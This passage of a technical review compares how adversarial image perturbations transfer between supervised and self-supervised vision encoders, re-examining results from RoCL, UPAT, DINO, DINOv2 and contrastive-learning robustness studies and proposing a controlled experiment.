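| AT | 84.25% | – | 77.3% (7.0) | – | 64.2% (20.1) |
| ALP | 85.12% | 63.6% (21.5) | 78.4% (6.7) | 45.1% (40.0) | 67.0% (18.1) |
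| TRADES | 83.11% | 61.2% (21.9) | – | 41.7% (41.4) | – |
| UPAT-Linear | 83.82% | 68.1% (15.7) | 77.9% (5.9) | 43.1% (40.7) | 65.4% (18.4) |
| UPAT-AT | 81.17% | 69.4% (11.8) | 79.5% (1.7) | 44.3% (36.9) | 67.7% (13.5) |

At face value, UPAT-AT is clearly more robust to these attacks than any of the supervised models. Adversarial examples generated on AT at 8/255 lower its accuracy by 11.8 points and that of TRADES by 21.9. Higher clean accuracy can't explain this lead, as it could for RoCL, because UPAT-AT has the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

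However, the clean accuracies listed here for the supervised baselines may come from different checkpoints than the accuracies under attack, as they do in the SwARo table. The AT and TRADES targets' four accuracies under attack are all within half a point of those in Kim and colleagues' table, but the clean accuracies are 2.6 points higher for AT and 6.1 points higher for TRADES. Two TRADES models that differ this much on clean images could have nearly the same accuracy under attack at both budgets, but it would be quite a coincidence.

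The conclusion depends partly on which clean accuracy for TRADES is correct. With Kim and colleagues' 77.03%, TRADES would drop 15.8 points under AT-made examples at 8/255, instead of 21.9. UPAT-Linear dropped 15.7, so its advantage would disappear. UPAT-AT's drop would still be 4 points smaller than TRADES's at 8/255, but 1.5 points larger at 16/255, although its accuracy under attack would remain higher. UPAT-AT keeps its advantage over AT under TRADES-made examples at both budgets, whichever clean accuracy is correct.

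UPAT-Linear and UPAT-AT can be compared without the supervised baselines. Both train the encoder the same way but differ in how they train the last layer. Training the last layer on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points but raised accuracy under all four transferred attacks by 1.2 to 2.3 points. Wang, Lin and colleagues report a larger gain of 7.5 points under a white-box attack at 8/255. This difference makes sense because transferred attacks do less damage for the last layer to prevent.

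In the RoCL comparison, the target model's head was trained on clean data. A robust head might have reduced RoCL's drop in accuracy by a few points and given it a real advantage over TRADES at 8/255. The SwARo comparison has the same weakness if its targets also had heads trained on clean data, which the paper doesn't specify.

Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't test UPAT against attacks from label-free sources, which were the most damaging to contrastive targets in the SwARo table. UPAT is so similar to RoCL that a RoCL source might do much better against it than AT did. UPAT's white-box results may also be overstated, because they resemble the PGD results that overstated RoCL's robustness. When the Euclidean budget doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, UPAT-AT's accuracy falls by only 3.4 points, compared with 12.8 for AT, and there are no AutoAttack results to check whether gradient masking explains this.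 Possible masking doesn't undermine UPAT's resistance to transferred attacks, which don't use its gradients, but it makes it harder to know how much a better source could achieve.

### What a controlled comparison would need

The three papers cover early label-free methods. Their tables contain no results for DeACL or DynACL++, which match or slightly exceed AT under AutoAttack with a frozen encoder, so the comparison between the strongest models of each kind remains open. A better experiment would not be conceptually difficult. It would need the following:

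- **Several training runs of each method.** Separate runs make it possible to attack a model from a copy of its own kind, which fills the empty diagonal. They also show how much results vary by chance. *Cluster Guided Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a recent method for hardening encoders without labels, gives the mean and standard deviation of its white-box scores. Transfer results need the same treatment.
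- **The same sources for every target.** These should include ordinary, AT, TRADES and label-free models, with the result for the worst source reported beside the average.
- **Matching heads.** Each encoder should have both a clean-trained head and one trained on attacked images, and the supervised models should have their last layers retrained in the same two ways.
- **A supervised model with contrastive augmentation.** Without one, any difference between AT and a contrastive encoder could come from the crops and colour changes instead of the loss.
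- **Complete results for each checkpoint.** Clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and accuracy under transfer should all come from the same saved weights, and the transfer results should use only images that every target classifies correctly.
- **Stronger transfer attacks.** Besides plain PGD, each target should face attacks with momentum and random input transformations. If an attack starts from augmented images, the targets' accuracy on those images without a perturbation is an essential baseline.

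Training takes most of the computing time. Kim and colleagues needed 41.7 hours on two graphics cards to train one RoCL encoder. Wahed and colleagues needed about 5 hours and 20 minutes per 100 epochs for SwARo, or more than 100 hours for the full 2,000 epochs. Training each encoder three times would take a small laboratory several weeks on the same hardware, which may be why the papers relied on single models and borrowed baselines. The transfer test takes comparatively little time. Five methods with three runs each give 15 models and 210 source-target pairs of different models, but the attacker makes the examples only once per source, and testing a target on them takes a single pass through the images.

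## Whether attacks cross between supervised and ordinary self-supervised encoders

The label-free encoders in the SwARo table seemed to share weaknesses, but all of them had been adversarially trained with similar settings. Most public encoders have had no adversarial training, and two studies of how well attacks transfer among such encoders reached opposite conclusions. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) found that self-supervised training makes attacks transfer more easily between transformers and convolutional networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks hardly transfer between models trained with different objectives.

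### The DINO transfer matrix

Rando and colleagues compared four ImageNet classifiers. Two are vision transformers trained with DINO, a ViT-S and a larger ViT-B. The other two, a ViT-B and a ResNet-50, were trained on labels. They ran PGD on each model with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on all four. The table shows the targets' accuracy, with the drop from clean accuracy in parentheses. Entries without a drop are white-box results.

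| Source | DINO ViT-S | DINO ViT-B | Supervised ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.8% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| DINO ViT-S | 0.0% | 12.5% (65.4) | 41.1% (39.1) | 51.3% (24.4) |
| DINO ViT-B | 5.2% (71.6) | 0.0% | 31.4% (48.8) | 48.5% (27.2) |
| Supervised ViT-B | 47.1% (29.7) | 47.8% (30.1) | 0.8% | 59.7% (16.0) |
| ResNet-50 | 65.2% (11.6) | 68.4% (9.5) | 74.9% (5.3) | 0.1% |

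Rando and colleagues conclude that self-supervision "increases transferability in both directions" between transformers and convolutional networks, and their figures support this. Examples made on the DINO ViT-B lower the ResNet-50's accuracy by 27.2 points, compared with 16.0 for examples made on the supervised ViT-B. Examples made on the ResNet-50 lower the DINO ViT-B's accuracy by 9.5 points and the supervised ViT-B's by 5.3. However, the experiment includes only one supervised transformer, which came from a different code repository than the DINO models, so its training may have differed in more than the use of labels.

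The same table also contains evidence that attacks transfer best between models with the same objective. The two ViT-B sources have the same architecture, but attacks from the DINO one do 11.2 points more damage to the ResNet-50 than attacks from the supervised one, so the DINO model is probably a somewhat stronger source in general. Against the DINO ViT-S, the difference is 41.9 points. The extra 30.7 points suggest that the two DINO models share weaknesses that the supervised transformer lacks. The effect is smaller in proportional terms, because the damage grows 2.4-fold for the ViT-S and 1.7-fold for the ResNet-50. The DINO models also share training images and augmentations, so the objective may explain only part of the effect.

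Architecture also affects transfer. Examples made on the supervised ViT-B do almost twice as much damage to the self-supervised DINO ViT-B as to the supervised ResNet-50. Examples made on the ResNet-50 transfer poorly to all the transformers, regardless of how they were trained. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found the same asymmetry among CLIP encoders, which share one training objective. Attacks made on convolutional networks transferred poorly to transformers, but attacks made on transformers did transfer to convolutional networks. The low figures in the ResNet-50 row are therefore weak evidence about the effect of supervised training.

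### Robust and non-robust features

Li and colleagues set out to test a well-known explanation of transfer from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In that paper, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

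$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

For example, a feature for ear shape might score 0.6 on clean images and 0.4 under attack, while a feature for a faint texture scores 0.8 and −0.7. The texture is a useful but non-robust feature. Because ordinary training rewards only accuracy on clean images, a classifier will rely on the texture at least as much as on the ears, and an attacker can fool it by changing the texture.

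To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. To make a robust version of a labelled image x, they took another image at random, adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same internal features as x, and gave it x's label. If only features used by the robust network carry over, the new images should contain no other useful information about their labels. They repeated the process with an ordinary network to make a non-robust dataset, whose images still look mostly like the randomly chosen ones.

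They also made a dataset of relabelled adversarial examples. They perturbed a picture of a dog, for example, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". Nearly every label looks wrong to a person, yet networks trained on this dataset from scratch classified ordinary test photographs much more accurately than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% when the new labels were random and 43.7% when a fixed rule gave every image of a class the same wrong label. Training on the original images gave 95.3%.

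Attacks may transfer because non-robust features belong to the data. Separate networks trained on similar data would then learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that changes those features would fool all of these networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five architectures on relabelled examples made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these examples.

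Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example exploits features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that instead exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Such examples should transfer poorly even between two separately trained copies of the same model. But if most attacks change features of the data, they should also fool encoders that learned from the same images without labels.

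### How useful non-robust features are without labels

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are useful in general. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern added to training images of one class. A classifier can learn to get the right label from the pattern, but the pattern contains no information about what the class looks like. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training.

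They therefore trained encoders on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with four objectives: supervised learning, contrastive learning (SimCLR), masked-image modelling (MAE) and diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from images. They then trained a linear probe on each encoder and tested it on ordinary images. Some methods give lower accuracy than others even on natural images, so they report a ratio called relative usefulness:

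$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the filtered images}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

Under contrastive learning, relative usefulness was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.433 for the non-robust ones. The lowest score across all four objectives was 0.791 for robust images and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' supervised experiments, the two kinds had scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. Results were similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where non-robust images scored 0.645 under supervised learning and 0.141 under diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for the training objective they came from.

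Low usefulness doesn't prove that an encoder ignores a feature. In the non-robust dataset, the label matches only a faint perturbation, while the visible picture shows something else. Labels direct a supervised network towards the perturbation. Self-supervised pre-training has no labels to favour the perturbation over the visible picture, and SimCLR's crops and colour changes may erase it. The robust images avoid this problem because Li and colleagues didn't limit how much their pixels could change, so the labelled object is usually visible. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs might still respond strongly to the perturbations that it failed to learn from in this dataset.

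A second experiment leaves less room for other explanations. Li and colleagues made non-robust images with each of the self-supervised encoders, starting from random noise so that no other picture was visible. They then trained new models on these images with all four objectives. The table shows the new models' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Encoder used to make the images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
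|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Contrastive learning reached 60% accuracy on the images made with a contrastive encoder. Supervised learning reached less than 19% on the same images, even though it had the labels. This is good evidence that the two objectives favour different faint patterns. The separation between objectives isn't complete, since contrastive learning learned almost as much from the masked-image patterns as masked-image modelling did.

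Li and colleagues also question whether ordinary training on robust images gives a fairly robust classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues had reported. They made robust images with an adversarially trained supervised model, trained encoders on them in the ordinary way and attacked the encoders using AutoAttack at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.5% with supervised training, 2.7% with masked-image modelling and 0.2% with contrastive learning. Filtering the data is therefore not enough to make an encoder robust, and some of the vulnerability must come from how the network learns.

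### Raising one loss while tracking the other

If two objectives depend on the same features, an attack on one should also harm the other. Li and colleagues tested this on two ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, one with labels and one with SimCLR. The supervised encoder had no projection head, so they froze the encoder and trained one. They then attacked each encoder twice, once to raise the cross-entropy loss and once to raise the contrastive loss, and recorded both losses during each attack. In each case, the attacked loss rose far more than the other, which changed only a little.

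Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, had reported something that sounds like the opposite. They attacked image classifiers in the usual way and found that the contrastive loss of the attacked images was higher than that of clean ones, although the attack never used it. They turned this into a defence. Before classifying an image, the defence searches for a second small perturbation that brings the contrastive loss back down:

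$$r = \arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le 2\epsilon} \; \ell_{\mathrm{con}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}} + r)$$

This search needs no label. With a TRADES model on CIFAR-10, the repair raised accuracy from 55.05% to 57.00% under 50-step PGD and from 53.16% to 60.67% under AutoAttack. The PGD gain is the better guide to how well the repair works on adversarial images, because most of the images in the AutoAttack test were clean. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) points out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model, and these examples came from a model that was already robust.

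Mao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss low. The more weight the attacker gave to the contrastive loss, the less often the classifier failed, which supports a connection between the contrastive and classification losses.

But their contrastive loss comes from a two-layer network placed on top of the classifier's own internal features, so an attack that distorts those features is likely to harm anything that uses them. The result is weak evidence about a contrastive encoder trained separately. The classifiers were also all adversarially trained, and Ghofrani and colleagues found that adversarial training makes representations more alike across objectives. Awad and colleagues attribute the stronger transfer from adversarially trained sources to changes in the sources' representations. Li and colleagues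 used ordinary encoders, where the two losses may have less in common.

The two findings are also compatible because they use different baselines. Mao and colleagues compared attacked images with clean ones, so even a modest rise in the contrastive loss is visible. The same rise looks small in the comparison by Li and colleagues, who measured an indirect attack against a direct one.

Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022) followed up Mao and colleagues' defence in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, giving each self-supervised task its own network. The tasks were contrastive learning, predicting an image's rotation and filling in its missing centre. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 63.9% without repair, 65.3% with Mao and colleagues' method and 65.6% with all three tasks. Separate networks can thus help undo an attack on a classifier, which suggests that the attack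 disturbs structure they also respond to. The effect is small, however, and Lawhon and colleagues didn't report how far the attack raised each network's loss.

### How much depends on the attacker's loss

Li and colleagues' loss test changes the attacker's objective but not the model, so it doesn't test transfer between models. In a follow-up experiment, they made adversarial examples by raising the contrastive loss, then removed its components one at a time and measured classification accuracy.

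| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.51% |
| Contrastive loss, with projection head and augmentation | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss, without augmentation | 70.21% |
| Contrastive loss, without projection head | 71.09% |
| Contrastive loss, without either | 59.76% |
| Feature distance | 33.20% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.78% |

Removing either the projection head or the augmentation made almost no difference, but removing both lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. A simple feature-distance attack did far more damage than attacks using any version of the contrastive loss, so raising that loss seems to use much of the attack's budget on changes that don't mislead a classifier. Poor results with such an attack don't show that a contrastive encoder is a poor source for transferred attacks, because an attacker can choose a different loss.

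For their transfer matrix, Li and colleagues removed this difference by giving every encoder a linear head and attacking all of them with cross-entropy. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised networks (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an Inception-V3), but poorly between encoders trained with different objectives. They conclude that the training objective affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

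The matrix can't fully support this conclusion, because the objective and the architecture change together. All three supervised models are convolutional networks, while the masked-image encoder is a small vision transformer and the diffusion model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. The matrix has no supervised transformer or U-Net, so only the contrastive encoder has a close supervised counterpart. Li and colleagues say both encoders in this pair use ResNet-50, but the training settings in their appendix list a ResNet-18 for contrastive learning. The contrastive encoder also trained with much stronger augmentation and for 2,000 epochs, compared with 50 for the supervised networks.

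### What could explain the disagreement

Rando and colleagues' results conflict with this less than their conclusion suggests. Attacks transfer much more easily between their two DINO models than between either one and the supervised transformer, as Li and colleagues would expect. The disagreement is over how much the training objective matters. In the ImageNet experiment, examples made on the DINO ViT-B lowered the supervised ViT-B's accuracy by 48.8 points, more than half its original value, so attacks can cross between objectives. When the supervised ViT-B was the source, changing the target's architecture protected it more than changing its objective did.

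The perturbation budget probably explains part of the difference in size. Li and colleagues' standard attack was AutoAttack at 4/255, about half of Rando and colleagues' budget. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests with an ordinary source, the same doubling of the budget more than doubled the success rate. AutoAttack also counts any error on the source as a success, whereas examples that make the source confidently wrong tend to transfer better. But neither the budget nor the choice of attack explains why attacks transferred easily between Li and colleagues' supervised networks, which presumably faced the same attack.

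Stronger attack methods can also affect how well attacks transfer. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, studied why large supervised transformers seemed to be poor sources of transferable attacks. With a momentum attack at 16/255, examples from a transformer with 86 million parameters transferred less well than those from a version with 5 million. A vision transformer processes an image in a series of blocks, each of which updates a summary vector called the class token. The usual attack uses only the final version of this vector. Attacking the class tokens from all the blocks at once greatly improved transfer. Naseer and colleagues concluded that the poor transfer was due to the attack method and not to what the transformers had learned.

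This may affect the DINO results, because the features that Rando and colleagues take from the DINO ViT-S combine the class tokens of its last four blocks. An attack through its classifier therefore reaches all four, whereas a standard supervised transformer classifies from the last block alone. Some of the DINO model's apparent strength as a source of transferred attacks could come from this difference. Nobody has tested this, but attacking both kinds of transformer through the same blocks would show whether it does.

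Attacks built on convolutional models also transfer better when the attack method is improved. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026), randomly resizing the image during the attack raised the success rate of ResNet-50 attacks from 34.9% to 49.2% against a vision transformer, and from 40.9% to 54.1% against a Swin transformer. Rando and colleagues used plain PGD, so their results probably understate how well attacks can transfer between models.

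Two other papers also give reason to doubt that self-supervised source models are inherently weak against supervised targets. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) trained small source models on a few images. Those that learned from rotated or scrambled images fooled classifiers more often than an earlier supervised baseline. These models also differed from the baseline in other ways, so the self-supervised task may not explain the whole improvement. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) uses DINO and MAE features to build transferable attacks.

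The classifier on top of the encoder is another variable. Two encoders can represent the same image with quite different numbers and still make identical predictions. Suppose one encoder outputs f(x), and another outputs Qf(x), where Q is an invertible matrix. If the first uses a linear classifier with weights w, the second can compensate with different weights:

$$\big(Q^{-\top} w\big)^{\top} Q f(x) = w^{\top} f(x)$$

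The two models then have the same gradients with respect to the image, so every attack that uses their classifiers transfers perfectly. Two encoders may therefore fail to resist each other's attacks even if their representations look different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses such a pair to show that a perturbation added to the internal features, instead of to the image, usually fails to transfer unless the two sets of features line up geometrically.

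Rando and colleagues froze the DINO ViT-S and trained a classifier on it to sort ImageNet pictures into nine broad groups, with 97.3% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on a larger ViT-B reduced accuracy to 7.7%. As a defence, they retrained only the classifier on a mixture of clean images and attacked images made on a substitute model, and accuracy on the ViT-B's examples rose to 66%. As with the hardened encoders, a classifier trained only on clean images can make an encoder look more vulnerable than it is.

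Pre-training data is less likely to explain the conflict, because most of the models within each study were pre-trained on the same dataset. It could still affect how well attacks transfer in general. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) adversarially fine-tuned the target models and tested attacks among ten kinds of self-supervised encoder, each pre-trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Attacks were easier to defend against when the source and target had been pre-trained on different datasets.

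Earlier studies of supervised models are less consistent. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) compared models pre-trained on ImageNet with models trained from random weights. Attacks transferred better between the pre-trained models for eye images and X-rays, but worse for pathology slides, where pre-training hadn't improved accuracy. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services and found that pre-trained source models were worse for untargeted attacks on object recognition but better for targeted ones, which aim for a chosen wrong label. Sharing a pre-training dataset probably helps an attacker most when both models still depend heavily on what they learned from it.

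Differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could also matter. A crop of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image contains very few pixels, so contrastive augmentation may have a larger effect on what an encoder learns there than on ImageNet. Neither study repeated its transfer experiment on the other's dataset. A direct test would be to train a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B on ImageNet, once with labels and once with a contrastive objective, and attack all four models at 4/255 and 8/255.

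### DINOv2 and DINOv3

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of encoders trained with different objectives. It attacked detectors that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, each made of a frozen encoder and a small classifier. The encoders were CLIP, which learned from captions, a Swin transformer, which learned from labels, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. It trained a substitute classifier for each source encoder and ran 14 steps of PGD through each one at 8/255. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer.

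| Source encoder | CLIP target | Swin target | DINOv2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | about 56% | 8–10% |
| Swin | about 56% | 99% | 8–10% |
| DINOv2 | 31% | 28% | 56% |

Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin more than half the time, even though the two models were trained with different objectives. DINOv2 was much harder to fool with attacks made on other models. This is nearly the reverse of Rando and colleagues' result for the original DINO, whose ViT-B lost 30 points to attacks made on a supervised transformer.

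The DINOv2 detector was also hard to fool directly. White-box PGD succeeded on every image with the CLIP and Swin detectors, but on only 62% with DINOv2. Musso and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that DINOv2's training gives it a smoother loss and that its register tokens, extra vectors that absorb unusually large internal values, also help. Undefended models rarely withstand a white-box attack at 8/255 on more than a third of images, and PGD's 14 steps may have been too few. In Rando and colleagues' tests, PGD at nearly the same budget reduced the original DINO models' accuracy to zero. Running AutoAttack on the detector would show whether DINOv2 is more robust or PGD missed adversarial images that exist.

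In the table, DINOv2's adversarial examples fooled the other two detectors about three times as often as theirs fooled DINOv2. Poor gradient alignment alone can't explain this difference, because the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the source. The target's gradient size, its confidence in its answers and the quality of the attack on the source could all contribute. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests that attacks may also transfer weakly between encoders because the encoders give weight to different regions of the same image. A perturbation concentrated on the regions most important to one encoder may then miss those that matter to another.

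The nearest evidence for DINOv3 concerns visible patches instead of faint perturbations. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, pasted printed-looking patterns onto pictures of people, at 30% to 60% of the image's size, to make classifiers miss the person. The patches succeeded 99.97% of the time against the original DINO and 65.17% of the time against DINOv3. Against two supervised transformers, the rates were 66.40% and 40.04%. They describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they appear to have transferred the method rather than the patches. They list a separate number of optimisation steps for each target, which suggests they made a new patch for each one. The only patch they show crossing between models went from one supervised transformer to the other, where it lowered the classifier's confidence on a single picture from 99.35%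 to 30.28%.

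## Which features of self-supervised training make an encoder more or less sensitive

A transferred attack does little damage if the target's gradient is small or if it aligns poorly with the source's. The dispute over how well attacks transfer between encoders trained with different objectives is mostly about alignment. Gradient size, which reflects how sensitive the target is to small input changes in general, is easier to study because researchers can attack each encoder directly, without a source model.

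At 8/255 such a test is useless for ordinary encoders, since white-box PGD takes nearly all of them to zero. Most of the comparisons below therefore use budgets of 1/255 or less. These budgets matter for transfer because of the first-order estimate. If an attack achieves a share s of the white-box effect, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx s\,\epsilon \sum_i |b_i|$$

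where b is the target's gradient. A transferred attack at 8/255 with s = 3% is then about as harmful as white-box FGSM at 0.25/255. Two encoders that both collapse under white-box attacks at 8/255 can still differ a lot under transferred ones.

### Small margins between classes

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that contrastive training makes encoders more sensitive than supervised training does. Contrastive methods usually scale every feature vector to the same length, so each image becomes a point on a sphere. Wang and Isola showed in 2020 that, with very many negatives, minimising the contrastive loss amounts to minimising

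$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_x \cdot z_{x^+}\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{z_x \cdot z_{x^-}/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term of the loss is low when the encoder places two views of one image close together. The second is low when it places different images far apart, so minimizing it spreads the images evenly over the sphere.

This even spread does not depend on class. Because of false negatives, training pushes two photographs of cats apart just as it does a cat and a truck. Each class then covers a broad region that nearly touches its neighbours, and many images end up close to a boundary. Supervised training can pull each class into a tight cluster with wide gaps around it. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues found that images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class when a contrastive encoder was trained with labels,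 but only 1.19 times when it was trained without them.

The step from small margins to sensitivity is less certain. Suppose an image's features lie a distance m from the nearest boundary, and a change of one unit in the image moves the features by at most L. The attacker then needs a perturbation of size

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{L}$$

Halving the margin halves this minimum only if L stays the same. Gupta and colleagues rely on deep classifiers typically being smooth, but L could still differ between training methods. An encoder with small margins could be fairly robust if small input changes barely alter its features.

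To test the argument, they trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with three losses, kept the augmentation nearly the same, and averaged the results over five runs. Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) treats all images of a class as positives.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.3% |
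| SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 13.7% |

SimCLR is the most sensitive throughout. Its comparison with SupCon is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in whether the loss uses class labels. SimCLR trails ordinary cross-entropy by less than it trails SupCon, and at a perturbation size of 8/255 its gap with cross-entropy is about the same as on clean images (2.8 points against 2.7). SupCon's advantage over cross-entropy disappears on CIFAR-100, where SupCon scores 11.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 13.6% for cross-entropy and 8.7% for SimCLR.

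Gupta and colleagues tested public encoders on ImageNet. FGSM at 0.25/255 lowered the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 38.2%, SimCLR from 69.0% to 24.3% and SwAV from 75.3% to 23.4%. SwAV has no negatives, but it forces images to spread evenly over its clusters, so its sensitivity fits the theory. BYOL, which also has no negatives and trains one network to predict another's features, had 39.4% accuracy under the attack, slightly more than the supervised model.

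Vision transformers fit the theory less well. At 1/255, FGSM left a supervised ViT-B with 43.4% accuracy, DINO with 22.2% and MoCo v3 with 13.2%, although their clean accuracies were within 5 points of each other. DINO, which trains without negatives, did better than MoCo v3, as the theory predicts, but it was still far more sensitive than the supervised model. In Rando and colleagues' experiment, attacks made on a supervised ResNet-50 did more damage to a DINO ViT-B than to a supervised one, even though the supervised one shared the source's training objective and should have been easier to fool. A lower sensitivity in the supervised model may help explain this result.

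Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in video classifiers. CVRL, a contrastive model, and a supervised model had nearly the same clean accuracy (60.2% and 59.4%) on UCF101, a set of human action clips. An FGSM attack at 1/255 cut CVRL's accuracy to 6.0% and the supervised model's to 26.6%.

### Removing false negatives

If false negatives cause the problem, removing them should help. Self-supervised training has no labels to identify them, but images of the same class tend to have similar features. Gupta and colleagues therefore use adaptive false negative cancellation, which drops any negative whose similarity to the current image exceeds a threshold. Similarity is unreliable early in training, so the threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the features improve.

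Removing false negatives with an adaptive threshold raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.8% to 33.6% under FGSM at 8/255, and from 13.7% to 19.3% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Both gains close a little over half the gap to SupCon and put the encoder ahead of the cross-entropy classifier. A fixed threshold of 0.9 gave smaller gains (30.1% and 17.4%). Two earlier methods that remove false negatives reached clean accuracy of about 95%, compared with 93.5% for the adaptive method, but only about 15% under AutoAttack, so higher clean accuracy alone does not explain the improvement in robustness.

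The same remedy also helped encoders that had already been adversarially trained, by 2.3 points for RoCL and 1.5 for ACL under AutoAttack at 8/255. False negatives seem to make SimCLR-style encoders more sensitive, but these experiments don't establish that they matter as much in other self-supervised methods.

### Seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares seven public self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one and describes self-supervised models as generally more robust in image classification. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) report results for each attack in the paper's supplementary material. On ImageNet, they ran 18 per-image attacks, which compute a new perturbation for each picture, and 16 universal attacks, which apply the same perturbation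 to every picture.

The table shows what share of its clean accuracy each model lost. A fall from 80% to 40%, for example, is a loss of 50%. The last column is for linear probes under FGSM at 0.25/255.

| Encoder | All attacks, ImageNet | Per-image, ImageNet | Universal, ImageNet | FGSM, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 65% |
| BYOL | 48% | 56% | 39% | 67% |
| VICReg | 48% | 54% | 42% | 64% |
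| Barlow Twins | 49% | 54% | 43% | 64% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| DINO | 55% | 64% | 44% | 71% |
| Supervised | 55% | 59% | 50% | 53% |
| SwAV | 57% | 63% | 50% | 79% |

Across all attacks combined, five self-supervised encoders do better than the supervised one, DINO ties with it and SwAV does worse. Much of the five encoders' advantage comes from the universal attacks. Under per-image attacks, SimCLR, DINO and SwAV all lose more accuracy than the supervised encoder, and under FGSM on CIFAR-10, every self-supervised encoder does.

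The count of five may also be too high, because the Barlow Twins and VICReg results may come from the same weights. They differ by 0.05 points or less under 16 of the 18 per-image attacks on ImageNet, and separately trained networks almost never agree so closely. The other two attacks both involve transformed copies of the image.

FGSM's single step probably overshoots at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, so its results at that budget are a poor measure of sensitivity. The self-supervised probes keep between 47.5% and 59.9% accuracy and the supervised probe 29.7%, which reverses the result at the smaller budget. But the self-supervised probes all scored lower at 0.25/255 than at 1/255, and true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget. PGD at 1/255 reduces all eight probes to almost zero.

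Çağatan et al. and Gupta et al. differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Under FGSM at 0.25/255 on ImageNet, both report 24.3% for SimCLR and 39.4% for BYOL, and their figures for the supervised ResNet-50 are within a point of each other. Çağatan et al. added several of the more robust encoders and the universal attacks.

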